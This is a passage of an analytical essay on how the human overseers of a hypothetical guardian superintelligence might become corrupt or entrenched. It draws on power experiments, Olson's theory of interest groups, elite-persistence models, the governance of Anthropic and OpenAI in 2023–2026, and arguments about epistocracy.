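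### What power does to people in experiments

Power may corrupt officials, or those who misuse it may have been selfish before they had any. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by assigning power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with students at a Swiss university in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. In the basic version, a leader received 220 points and one follower received 190, and the points were worth real money. The leader could keep this split, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more, which left the follower with 60 fewer. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and took 180 from their followers.

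| Followers | Options | Chance of a selfish choice |
|---|---|---|
| One | Three | 39% |
| Three | Three | 61% |
| One | Four | 59% |
| Three | Four | 78% |

In a second experiment, participants first said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent chose the selfish option. The leaders heard this result before they played, yet those who gained power still became more selfish. People who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not stop them becoming more selfish as their power grew. Leaders with both high power and high testosterone behaved worst.

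These effects are large, but part of them may come from the design of the game. A leader choosing at random would pick a selfish option one time in three from the short menu and half the time from the long one. With three followers, the 60-point loss is also split into 20 points each, so taking the money may have felt less cruel. The stakes were a few dollars, and the leaders did not have to deal with their followers afterwards.

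Much of the other evidence on power is weaker still. Experimenters have often asked people to remember or imagine having power instead of giving them any. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) report in *The problem of demand effects in power studies* that 54 per cent of the manipulations in 399 experiments worked this way. In their own study of 1,632 people, some participants recalled a time when they had power, while others got real control over who received lottery tickets. In the version that made the study's purpose most obvious, 46 per cent of participants guessed that it was about power and risk, against 7 per cent in the version that made it least obvious. Power slightly raised people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, but had no significant effect on the risks they took with real money.

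Khademi and colleagues tested risk-taking, so their result does not refute the finding on selfishness, which also came from a study that used real power. But their result casts doubt on many of the studies that people cite to show that power corrupts. In two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, the standard recall and word tasks did not even make people feel more powerful. Galinsky, who helped to popularize the recall task, replies that it works less well, or even has the opposite effect, when people struggle to remember a time when they had power.

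Other researchers doubt that power changes everyone in the same way. *Out of Control!?* sets out the view that it amplifies whatever dispositions a person already has. *Cheating at the Top* concludes that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than holding power does. If so, selecting overseers carefully would help, but people with dominant personalities may be the most eager to apply. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior* reports an experiment in which people who had already held power were more willing to behave dishonestly to win it and keep it.

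### Corruption, self-deception and persistence

Overseers' interests could diverge from the public's in three ways, each of which calls for different evidence. An overseer is corrupt if she knowingly uses her office for private gain, like the officials who took bribes. She deceives herself if she sincerely but wrongly believes that what benefits the council also benefits everyone else. The organization can also persist without private gain or false belief, because nobody has the job of ending it.

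It seems most likely that the overseers would stay on after they were no longer needed. The American charity now called the March of Dimes is a benign example. It raised money to defeat polio, and after an effective vaccine arrived in 1955, it turned to birth defects instead of closing. Overseers would find it even harder to know when to stop, because fifty years without incident could mean either that the guardian was working or that the danger had passed. A cautious council would continue in either case, and it might be right to do so.

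Self-deception is harder to observe in real institutions, but Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues measured it in an experiment. They gave pairs of people the same file on a road accident and asked them to settle the claim, one as plaintiff and the other as defendant. They also paid participants for accurately predicting what a judge had awarded. When participants learned their role before reading the file, 28 per cent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards. People had read the evidence in their own favour even though they would have earned more by reading it accurately. Overseers would always know their role before they read the evidence, and few outsiders would have enough information to correct them.

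Corruption is the hardest to predict, because it depends more on the individuals and on how likely they are to be caught. Having more overseers gives some protection against it. Suppose each of twelve overseers has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the rest. There is about a 72 per cent chance that at least one is corrupt, but about a 1 in 20,000 chance that at least seven are, which is enough to carry a vote.

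That protection doesn't work against a shared bias, because all twelve would hold the same kind of office and lean the same way. One overseer's corruption can also make the others' more likely. Once a few Soviet officials were taking bribes, the others had less reason to refuse and more reason not to report them.

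## Special interests in long-stable societies and Olson's argument

The sixth premise is that nothing outside the oversight body dislodges its members. War and revolution have removed many ruling groups that would not have left on their own, including Venice's, which fell to Napoleon's army. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that upheavals also break up lobbies, cartels and unions, and that these groups accumulate in countries that go long enough without one. If he was right, a guardian superintelligence that kept the peace would also help keep such groups in place.

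### Why small groups organize first

Olson's argument builds on his earlier book, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), about when people with a common interest will act on it. Suppose a country has five steelmakers, and a tariff on imported steel would raise their joint profits by $50 million a year. Campaigning for the tariff would cost $2 million. Each firm would gain $10 million a year, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still profit.

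The tariff also costs the country's 20 million households $60 million a year in higher prices, or $3 each. A campaign against it would cost $2 million too, so households as a group would save $30 for every dollar they spent. But no household will spend $2 million to save $3. If they split the cost, each would pay only ten cents, but a household that keeps its ten cents still gets cheaper steel if the others pay, which Olson called free riding. If the others don't pay, its ten cents achieves nothing.

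Large groups can overcome free riding by offering members-only benefits, such as cheap insurance, or by threatening nonmembers with ostracism or violence. According to Heckelman's survey of the theory, *Explaining the Rain* (2007), Olson expected small groups to form more easily, partly because their members can see who isn't contributing. Even small groups need time to organize, so the number of groups should grow as long as nothing breaks them up.

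Most special-interest groups will seek a larger share of the country's income, because they gain more from that than from making the country richer. Olson called such groups distributional coalitions. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of the economy and can gain $1 million from a rule that costs the country $50 million in lost output. Its members bear 1 per cent of that loss, or $500,000, so they are still $500,000 better off. They would gain from the rule until the loss reached $100 million. A group that made up a third of the economy would lose from the same rule once the loss passed $3 million. Olson called such broad groups encompassing and thought they did much less harm.

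According to Econlib, an online economics library, successful lobbying encourages more lobbying. When other industries see that steelmakers have won protection from imports, they form lobbies of their own, and each new restriction makes the economy a little slower to adapt. Upheaval can clear these groups away, but Olson did not think constant upheaval helped, because it gives people new chances to grab income. He expected growth to be fastest just after an upheaval, when people thought stability would follow.

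### Britain, Germany, Japan and the American states

Olson's best-known evidence is the contrast between the winners and losers of the Second World War. Britain had gone longer than any other large nation without dictatorship, invasion or revolution. It had a powerful network of trade unions and other interest groups, and its economy had grown more slowly in the twentieth century than those of other large democracies. In West Germany and Japan, dictatorship, defeat and occupation had broken up the old groups, and both economies grew very fast after the war. Greenspun's *How rich countries die* (2009), a blog post on Olson's book, explains that the new German and Japanese unions tended to be broad, so they had a stake in the whole economy.

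Three countries are too few to test the argument, so Olson also compared the American states. He measured a state's age from the year it joined the Union, except in the former Confederacy, where he started from the end of the Civil War because he thought Reconstruction had rebuilt the institutions there. Older states had higher labor union membership, and states with higher union membership had slower income growth.

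### What the later tests measured

Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works that tested the theory, some with regressions on growth rates and others with detailed histories of particular countries. He concluded that it was "generally but certainly not universally supported". Bischoff, in *Model uncertainty, political learning, and institutions*, reviewed much the same literature and found only limited support. Their conclusions differ partly because the theory includes several claims, some much better supported than others.

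| Claim | What researchers found, according to Bischoff |
|---|---|
| Countries that have been stable for longer have more interest groups | Mixed results, which depend heavily on how a study defines stability |
| Countries with more interest groups grow more slowly | Weak or no support in most studies |
| Countries that have been stable for longer grow more slowly | Support in most studies |

Most tests of Olson's argument compare stability with growth and leave out interest groups, because few countries have good counts of them. These tests could find the result he predicted even if interest groups had nothing to do with it. The sixth premise depends on the claim that groups accumulate in stable societies, which only a handful of studies have tested directly. None of the growth comparisons measures how hard it is to remove a ruling group.

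Better counts of interest groups have somewhat strengthened Olson's case. Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2007), in *Special-Interest Groups and Growth*, assembled new data on the number of groups in 86 countries at two points in time. Countries with more groups had slower growth in their economies, capital stocks and productivity. *Consistent Estimates of the Impact of Special Interest Groups on Economic Growth* suggests why earlier studies may have underestimated the effect. Researchers usually have to rely on a rough proxy for the groups' power, which biases the estimated effect toward zero, and a method that corrects for this gives a larger effect.

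Interest groups may also do some good. Heckelman and Wilson (2014), in *Interest Groups and the "Rise and Decline" of Growth*, found that countries with more of them had steadier growth. People who had accepted a guardian to avoid disasters might also accept slower growth if it were steadier.

Hager's thesis *Special Interest Groups and Growth* (2020), the most recent attempt to combine the results, used regression to test whether the studies' designs had influenced their findings. Hager suggested that the theory is too broad to test with statistics alone and that a proper test would also have to examine each country's institutions.

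### Other explanations for slow growth in stable countries

Germany and Japan may have grown quickly simply because the war had destroyed much of their capital. Countries that are rebuilding factories and railways normally grow fast until they catch up. France, which Bischoff gives as another example, also grew quickly after heavy losses. On this account, upheaval is followed by growth because it destroys capital, and the fate of interest groups hardly matters.

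Bischoff proposed another explanation that doesn't involve interest groups. Voters and politicians don't fully understand the economy, so they have to learn by trying policies out. Parties in a long-stable democracy are burdened by their past positions, so they start at a disadvantage when the economy changes. He added that good institutions can make successful adjustment more likely, so two equally old democracies might differ a great deal in how well they adjust.

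Age is a poor measure for other reasons too. Most studies compare old and young countries at one time rather than following each country as it ages. Researchers must also decide which events reset a country's age to zero, and a wrong choice can spoil the comparison, as the example of the American South below shows.

Stable countries have also broken up some protected interests. Until the mid-1970s the US government protected the profits of railroads, truckers and airlines by keeping new competitors out. President Ford's administration pushed to end this, and by 1980 Congress had deregulated all three industries without a war or a revolution. The steel tariff arithmetic alone hardly explains this, since a few companies had much to lose and each customer had little to gain. But the companies could not choose who sat in Congress, and a council that chose its own members would have no such legislature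 to overrule it.

### How elites survive a change of rules

Olson counted the Confederate states' years of stability from 1865, but the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, in *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence*, argue that the southern elite survived its defeat. The slaves gained their freedom and the vote, but the planters blocked plans to give each freed family land. After the last northern troops left in 1877, the planters used literacy tests and poll taxes to take the vote away. The economy still depended on low-paid, poorly educated labour. Average income in the South was about 70 per cent of the national level before the war and still only about 50 per cent in the 1940s. Olson could answer that he expected fast growth only under a free legal order, which the South did not have.

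Acemoglu and Robinson explain this by distinguishing formal power, which constitutions and voting rules allocate, from informal power, which comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organize. An elite that loses formal power in a reform may respond by lobbying, bribing or intimidating more than before.

In their model, the elite's informal power is φΘ, where Θ is its members' total spending on influence and φ is the power that each unit of spending buys. The citizens' power is a random amount, high when they happen to organize well, plus a fixed advantage η if the country is a democracy. If the elite's power is at least as great as the citizens', each elite member gains R. Members raise their spending until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs:

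φ f(φΘ − η) R = 1

The function f is the probability density of the citizens' random strength, so φ f(φΘ − η) is how much one more unit of spending raises the elite's chance of prevailing. Because φ and R are the same in a democracy and a dictatorship, φΘ − η must be the same too. So when democracy gives citizens an advantage of η, the elite spends η/φ more and prevails just as often as in a dictatorship.

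Suppose that R is 10, φ is 1, and the chance that the citizens' random strength falls below any level x is 1 − e<sup>−x</sup>. Without democracy, the elite spends about 2.3 units in all and prevails 90 per cent of the time. If democracy gives the citizens an advantage of 2, the elite spends 4.3 and still prevails 90 per cent of the time. If reformers halve either what each member gains (R) or what each unit of spending buys (φ), the elite's chance falls to 80 per cent, and if they halve both, it falls to 60 per cent.

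A large enough formal advantage can change the outcome. If η were 7, a member acting alone would have to spend 9.3 units for a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10, which is worth only 9 on average. If no member expected the others to contribute, nobody would, and the citizens would always prevail. But members who trusted one another to contribute would still do so. In a longer version of the model, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, similarly found that strong democratic rules can make democracy permanent, though this may depend on what people expect.

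The exact offset is a special case. If lobbying and intimidation work less well in a democracy, the elite makes up only part of what it loses. In the model, ordinary citizens spend nothing on influence because each has too little to gain, which is Olson's free-rider problem. The size of the elite matters for the same reason. In the longer version, the total gain from controlling policy is fixed, so each member's share is larger when there are fewer members.

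Acemoglu and Robinson describe another way for bad government to survive a change of rulers, which they name after Michels' iron law. Newcomers replace the old elite, sometimes with popular support, then keep its powers because those powers protect them too. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Bolivia, Ghana, Haiti and Zimbabwe, where different groups have held power while policies changed surprisingly little.

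### What a guardian would prevent

Olson thought that war, revolution and collapse break up interest groups. A guardian superintelligence that prevented these upheavals would give more groups time to organize around its overseers with each decade. The most likely would be licensed laboratories, the contractors who inspected them, and the regions that hosted the guardian's computers. If a restriction on new licences were worth a total of $8 billion to five laboratories and cost every other person on Earth $1, each laboratory would have an average of $1.6 billion at stake, and few other people would notice the cost.

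This inference assumes that interest groups accumulate in peacetime, for which the evidence is mixed, and that upheaval removes them. Olson's examples of Germany and Japan may support the second assumption, but planters in the American South kept their power after losing the Civil War, and in countries such as Haiti new rulers took over the powers of the old ones. If upheaval does not reliably remove interest groups, the public would lose less from a guardian that prevented it than Olson's theory implies, even without counting the lives saved.

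The inference also assumes that the guardian would block peaceful shocks as well as violent ones. Mechanical cotton pickers, the migration of black workers to the North, the civil rights movement and the federal government ended the planters' hold on the South. In the model's terms, machines and migration reduced what the elite gained from cheap labour, and the civil rights movement reduced what the elite's informal power could achieve. A guardian built to stop pandemics and wars would not need to prevent any of this. But its overseers would decide which new technologies were too dangerous to allow, and they might see a mass movement against them as a threat to the guardian.

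Overseers differ somewhat from the groups Olson had in mind, because a lobby has to persuade a government, while the council would already hold formal power. Olson's arithmetic suggests that the twelve overseers, who would bear almost none of the world's economic losses, would tolerate a very costly rule if they gained from it. A rule that made a pandemic more likely would be an exception, since overseers could catch the disease too.

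Acemoglu and Robinson's model matters most if somebody later tries to reform the council. If governments won the right to dismiss overseers by a vote, the overseers might work harder to influence those governments, by offering early access to new medicines or choosing what information ministers saw. Dismissals might then remain as rare as before. If the overseers could use the guardian for this, each unit of effort would bring far more influence. In the example above, raising φ from 1 to 10 raises the elite's chance from 90 to 99 per cent. Even against a formal advantage of 7, one member could then supply all the effort needed, about 1.2 units, and still come out ahead. A reform would therefore be more likely to succeed if it also reduced what overseers could gain from their seats and what they could offer or withhold.

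## How the AI oversight bodies of 2026 choose and remove their members

Small groups already oversee the companies that build the most capable AI, and some of them choose their own successors. They are the closest existing equivalent to a body that would oversee a guardian superintelligence, but none oversees a superintelligence, and each has authority over one company or advises one government. There are few of them, and they are too new to show how such a body changes as one generation of members replaces another. The oldest, OpenAI's nonprofit board, dates from 2015, and the others from 2023 or later.

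| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation board | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | US Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Five seats, four of them filled when the newest member joined | Eight at the end of 2025 | Four in 2024 | Four named leaders, perhaps with two more members |
| Who appoints members | Sitting trustees, in consultation with the company | Sitting directors | The foundation's board | The president |
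| Length of term | One year, renewable | No known limit | No known limit | No known limit |
| Who can remove members | The other trustees, at the yearly vote | A majority of the board | The foundation's board | The president |
| Required expertise | AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, across the group | None known | None known | None known |
| What it can stop | Nothing directly, but it elects most of the company's directors | Nothing directly, but it can replace the company's directors | The release of a model | Nothing on its own authority |

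The table omits the White House Accord of September 2026 and the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit because neither is a standing body with seats to fill.

### Anthropic's trust and its share offering

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up its trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who select and remove a share of its directors that would grow to a majority. According to Anthropic, the trustees are paid only for their time. It also says that the sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, a form of co-optation that gives the company a say in who oversees it.

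Four of the trust's five founding trustees had left by the time Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined. Only its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained. Paul Christiano left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Jason Matheny left because of a possible conflict of interest. The blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* called them the trust's two AI safety experts and expressed concern that nobody with similar expertise would replace them. The other two left around the time that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, joined.

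The four trustees now come from global health, national security, law and economics, and none is an AI researcher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). So these trustees have not used scarce technical knowledge to keep outsiders away, contrary to what one might expect from the argument about expertise. They may still have chosen people like themselves, since all four have held senior posts in prominent American institutions.

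Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offering gave the founders a formal power alongside the trust's. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds a second special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

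Each founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four founders can decide. If the trustees also decide by simple majority, three trustees are enough, so seven people could choose the whole board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. If the founders don't agree, their share generally follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders (Popular AI 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

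It is less clear that the trust could use its majority against the founders. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) counts four of the board's seven seats as the trust's. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news report, reports that the trust fills only three of these alone. It nominates the fourth, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

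Daniela Amodei, a founder and the president of Anthropic, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do this job but exempts companies controlled by one party, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust's power therefore allows a founder to help decide who fills the seat that the trust's majority depends on.

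An empty board seat can also weaken the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Jay Kreps, one of the directors the trust appointed, resigned in May 2026 and that his seat was still vacant on 7 October. The trust's appointees then held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

The trustees cannot directly stop a model's release. They have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI points out, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to persuade or replace the directors, while shareholders might be rewriting the trust. The original design let a large enough majority of shareholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise over time as the technology grew more powerful (Harvard Law School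 Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)). The trust would therefore become harder to undo just when a design mistake could do the most damage. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

He also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. According to The Standard, the founders' share then disappears and the directors move to three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Replacing a majority of the board by election would take at least two annual votes. Companies once commonly used staggered terms like these to defend against takeovers, and they would make a bad board as hard to remove as a good one.

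Anthropic's trustees have not yet publicly overruled the company. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit costs money. OpenAI's directors faced something closer to a test in 2023.

### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it created a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, it left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors chose their fellow directors and could dismiss the chief executive. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

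Three of OpenAI's nine directors left during 2023, and the board did not replace them. The remaining six were the chief executive, Sam Altman; the president and chair, Greg Brockman; the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, which would have taken five votes on a board of nine. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that evening.

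The board had the power to dismiss Altman, but its decision lasted five days. Over the weekend, investors pressed for his return. Talks failed, and on Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, their second in three days. Within hours Microsoft offered to employ Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned.

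Late on Tuesday the directors gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Only one of the six directors from the previous week kept a seat. Microsoft gained an observer without a vote, and Altman agreed to an outside investigation and stayed off the board until March 2024.

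Formally, the winning coalition at OpenAI was four of its six directors. But whoever ran the company also needed its staff, because it was worth little without them. To leave, the staff needed another employer, and Microsoft could take them at once because it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran it in its own data centres. Altman held no shares in OpenAI and had only one vote on the board, but he had the support of the people the company couldn't replace.

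The staff probably had mixed motives. They may not have concluded that Altman was right on the point in dispute, since the directors never gave them a detailed explanation. Many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended that deal.

It is also unclear whether the dismissal was about safety. According to the summary OpenAI published, the law firm that investigated found that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concern about safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the overseers relied on the person they supervised to tell them what he was doing.

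OpenAI's crisis is evidence that a self-appointing board can be forced out. But the employees, the investor and the executive who forced this one out, after it had tried to remove him, all had money or careers at stake. The public had no part in it, and a guardian's overseers might have no staff to resist them. This is also a single case in which the directors explained themselves badly, and a board that had set out its evidence on the first day might have stayed in place.

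### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI's commercial side became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose against profit, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control (SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*). The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. But almost all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, according to Fortune (2026), so they would mostly be disciplining themselves if they disciplined that board.

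Fortune also reports that Altman selected the current board. That seems too strong, because D'Angelo kept his seat after voting to dismiss him. But six of the seven outside directors serving at the end of 2025 joined when Altman returned or later. By the measure that Coles and colleagues used, about 86 per cent of them were co-opted, compared with an average of 47 per cent on American boards. Fortune quotes a critic named Fried, who thinks the current directors are unlikely to do anything crazy but wants founders to "imagine successors who are not as congenial".

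Outside officials have done more to restrain OpenAI than its shareholders have. OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. Delaware's attorney general then set conditions for the October restructuring. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors, can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk rules would allow it. The committee's chair, the machine learning professor Zico Kolter, must sit on the foundation's board and may not sit on the company's.

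This arrangement has some features a guardian's overseers would need. Someone with technical expertise can stop a release, and voters elect the officials who insisted on this. But the committee's other members may still sit on both boards, and the foundation chooses them all. The attorneys general could bargain only because OpenAI needed their consent to restructure.

OpenAI may also sell shares to the public. It confidentially submitted a draft filing in June 2026 but had not decided on timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). SmartAsset reports that Altman thinks a listing is unlikely before 2027. New shareholders could become another group the directors have to please.

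### The accord, the Force and the evaluators

The US government has mostly left oversight with the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as voluntary self-policing, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits, the auditor will have a reason to please the company.

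Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. An order he signed on the day of the accord tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence", as STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) explains, so the name doesn't mean that any system has become a superintelligence.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a lawyer and former financial regulator, leads the Force. The other named leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, the leaders answer to Trump and his chief of staff and have 120 days to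 produce a report on risks, opportunities and the government's role. That would make the report due around the start of February 2027.

These officials cannot choose their own successors, because each serves at the pleasure of one elected president. That avoids a self-perpetuating council but gives them only one person to please. Their task also resembles that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear technology. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes Trump as wanting the Force to keep America ahead. The Force must also examine the risks. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high".

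The promise most relevant to expertise is to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work inside a laboratory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to admitting them without waiting for its rivals. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's October filing kept the commitment, although the company would slow its pace only as part of an industry-wide effort.

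Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models and learn how a company handles them, which few outsiders can do now. Their independence would depend heavily on who chose them and who could remove them, since a company that could end the arrangement at will would have some influence over what they reported. Senator Symington had to join the Joint Committee to learn where the warheads were, but he could then use his vote in Congress to act on what he knew. An evaluator who found something alarming would instead have to convince the company's directors, unless the terms also allowed a report to someone outside.

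## Rule by the competent or by the public

None of the bodies that oversee AI companies in 2026 answers directly to the public, and one defence is that the public would decide badly. If the overseers of a guardian superintelligence understood it far better than anyone else, perhaps they would be right to keep the decisions to themselves. Philosophers have argued about this since Plato, who thought philosophers should be kings. David Estlund coined the term "epistocracy" in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) for rule by those judged to have the most relevant knowledge.

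### The case for epistocracy

The argument for rule by the competent has three premises: some political questions have correct answers, some people know more of those answers than others do, and greater knowledge justifies giving those people authority over the rest. According to *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), many democrats deny the first or second premise. Both are hard to deny in the case of a guardian, because whether a new virus could cause a pandemic has a correct answer that few people can work out.

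Aristotle pointed out that even if the ten wisest people are wiser than any other ten, a larger group that includes them may do better still. Similarly, several strong candidates working together on an exam would beat the best of them working alone. The epistocrat can reply that the wise could listen to outsiders and then vote without them.

In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed a compromise that would give everyone at least one vote and educated people more. He wanted to stop the largest class from passing laws without persuading anyone else, and he thought institutions should recognize that some opinions are worth more than others. Mulligan's *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* defends a modern version with the widest possible suffrage and votes weighted by competence.

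The American philosopher Jason Brennan tries to do without the third premise. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) starts with criminal trials. If a jury ignores the evidence, or convicts a man for being a Muslim, the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict, even if the same jury decided all its other cases well. Brennan thinks voters are in the jury's position, because governments also force momentous decisions on people who cannot refuse them. He concludes that citizens have a right to competent decisions, and suggests excluding incompetent voters, perhaps with an exam like a driving test. He concedes that this might also be unjust, but thinks it would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

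Brennan's principle supports a council of twelve less than it first seems to. It disqualifies the incompetent but gives experts no right to rule, and it requires each decision to be morally reasonable as well as competent. Overseers who understood AI perfectly but banned a rival system to protect their own seats would fail that test as badly as the jury did.

### "Who made you boss?"

Estlund accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. His *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) argues that "economists should have more votes" does not follow from "the economists know best". A nutritionist may know which diet is best for a patient, but she has no right to force him to follow it.

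Estlund himself holds that political authority needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept. A reasonable person can be mistaken. Someone who denies that the pope has special moral insight is neither crazy nor vicious, even if the pope does have it. So a claim to superior wisdom cannot justify power over people who reasonably doubt it.

Education is a harder case, because almost everyone agrees that a better-educated population would govern itself better. Estlund replies that educated people may differ from the rest of the population in ways that cancel the benefit. If graduates are mostly rich and white, they may share blind spots even when they mean well. A defender of Mill could draw a sample of graduates that matches the population by race, class and sex. But the sample could still overrepresent people with a bias that nobody has measured or thought of, and the history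 of literacy tests in the American South gives people good reason to suspect one.

Ingham and Wiens's *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* extends this objection to any procedure that selects voters by observed competence. Suppose the public divides evenly over whether a guardian should block every rival AI. Three in a hundred supporters of blocking pass a technical test, but only one in a hundred opponents do, because people who fear rival AIs are more likely to study the subject. Supporters then make up three-quarters of those who pass, and balancing the group by sex or nationality might not change that. The same gap would appear if studying the subject had convinced people that blocking was right, and no one could tell from the test scores which explanation is true.

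One weakness of Estlund's position is that almost any arrangement might fail so strict a standard. He admits that his argument also defeats some defences of equal voting, and he does not try to defend equal voting himself. He accepts that legislators, judges and appointed officials have more power than other citizens, but rejects superior wisdom as the basis for that power. Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further and treat representative democracy as a defensible kind of epistocracy, since representatives hold extra power but voters choose them. A council that the public could choose and dismiss might be acceptable on the same grounds.

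Another reply, in *Authority and Expertise*, is that experts' authority is meant to make up for other people's unreliability, so it is justified only if obeying the experts doesn't create a very similar problem. People who cannot judge a guardian would probably also struggle to judge which experts to trust about it.

A guardian raises a further difficulty for the epistocrat. Aristotle allowed one exception to his point about larger groups. If one person were so much wiser than everyone else that consulting the others added nothing, that person ought to rule. No human has been that wise, but a superintelligence might be. *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a workshop paper by Inoue from January 2026, classifies a single aligned superintelligence as a philosopher-king. If knowledge confers authority, the guardian should rule, and the overseers have no better claim than anyone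 else. Otherwise, the overseers need some other justification for their position.

### Dahl on nuclear weapons and guardians

The closest earlier treatment of this problem is Robert Dahl's work on nuclear weapons. According to Arms Control Wonk (2016), Dahl wrote in 1953 that democratic politics did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. He published *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* in 1985 and presented its argument in a lecture in Chile, *Las armas nucleares* (1985). He used "guardians" to mean an elite whose knowledge and virtue supposedly qualify them to govern without popular control. He argued that guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to pursue the public good, and that nobody has reason to expect all three.

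Nuclear policy depended on moral questions, such as whether a government may threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight, which targets are permissible, and whether surrender would at some point be better than fighting on. Dahl saw no reason to think that weapons specialists were especially good at such questions, and he suspected that their work might dull their moral sense.

Their technical judgement was also less reliable than it looked. The United States put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, despite critics' warnings that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and by 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads. In 1982 the warning centre of the North American air defence command still had no reliable emergency power supply.

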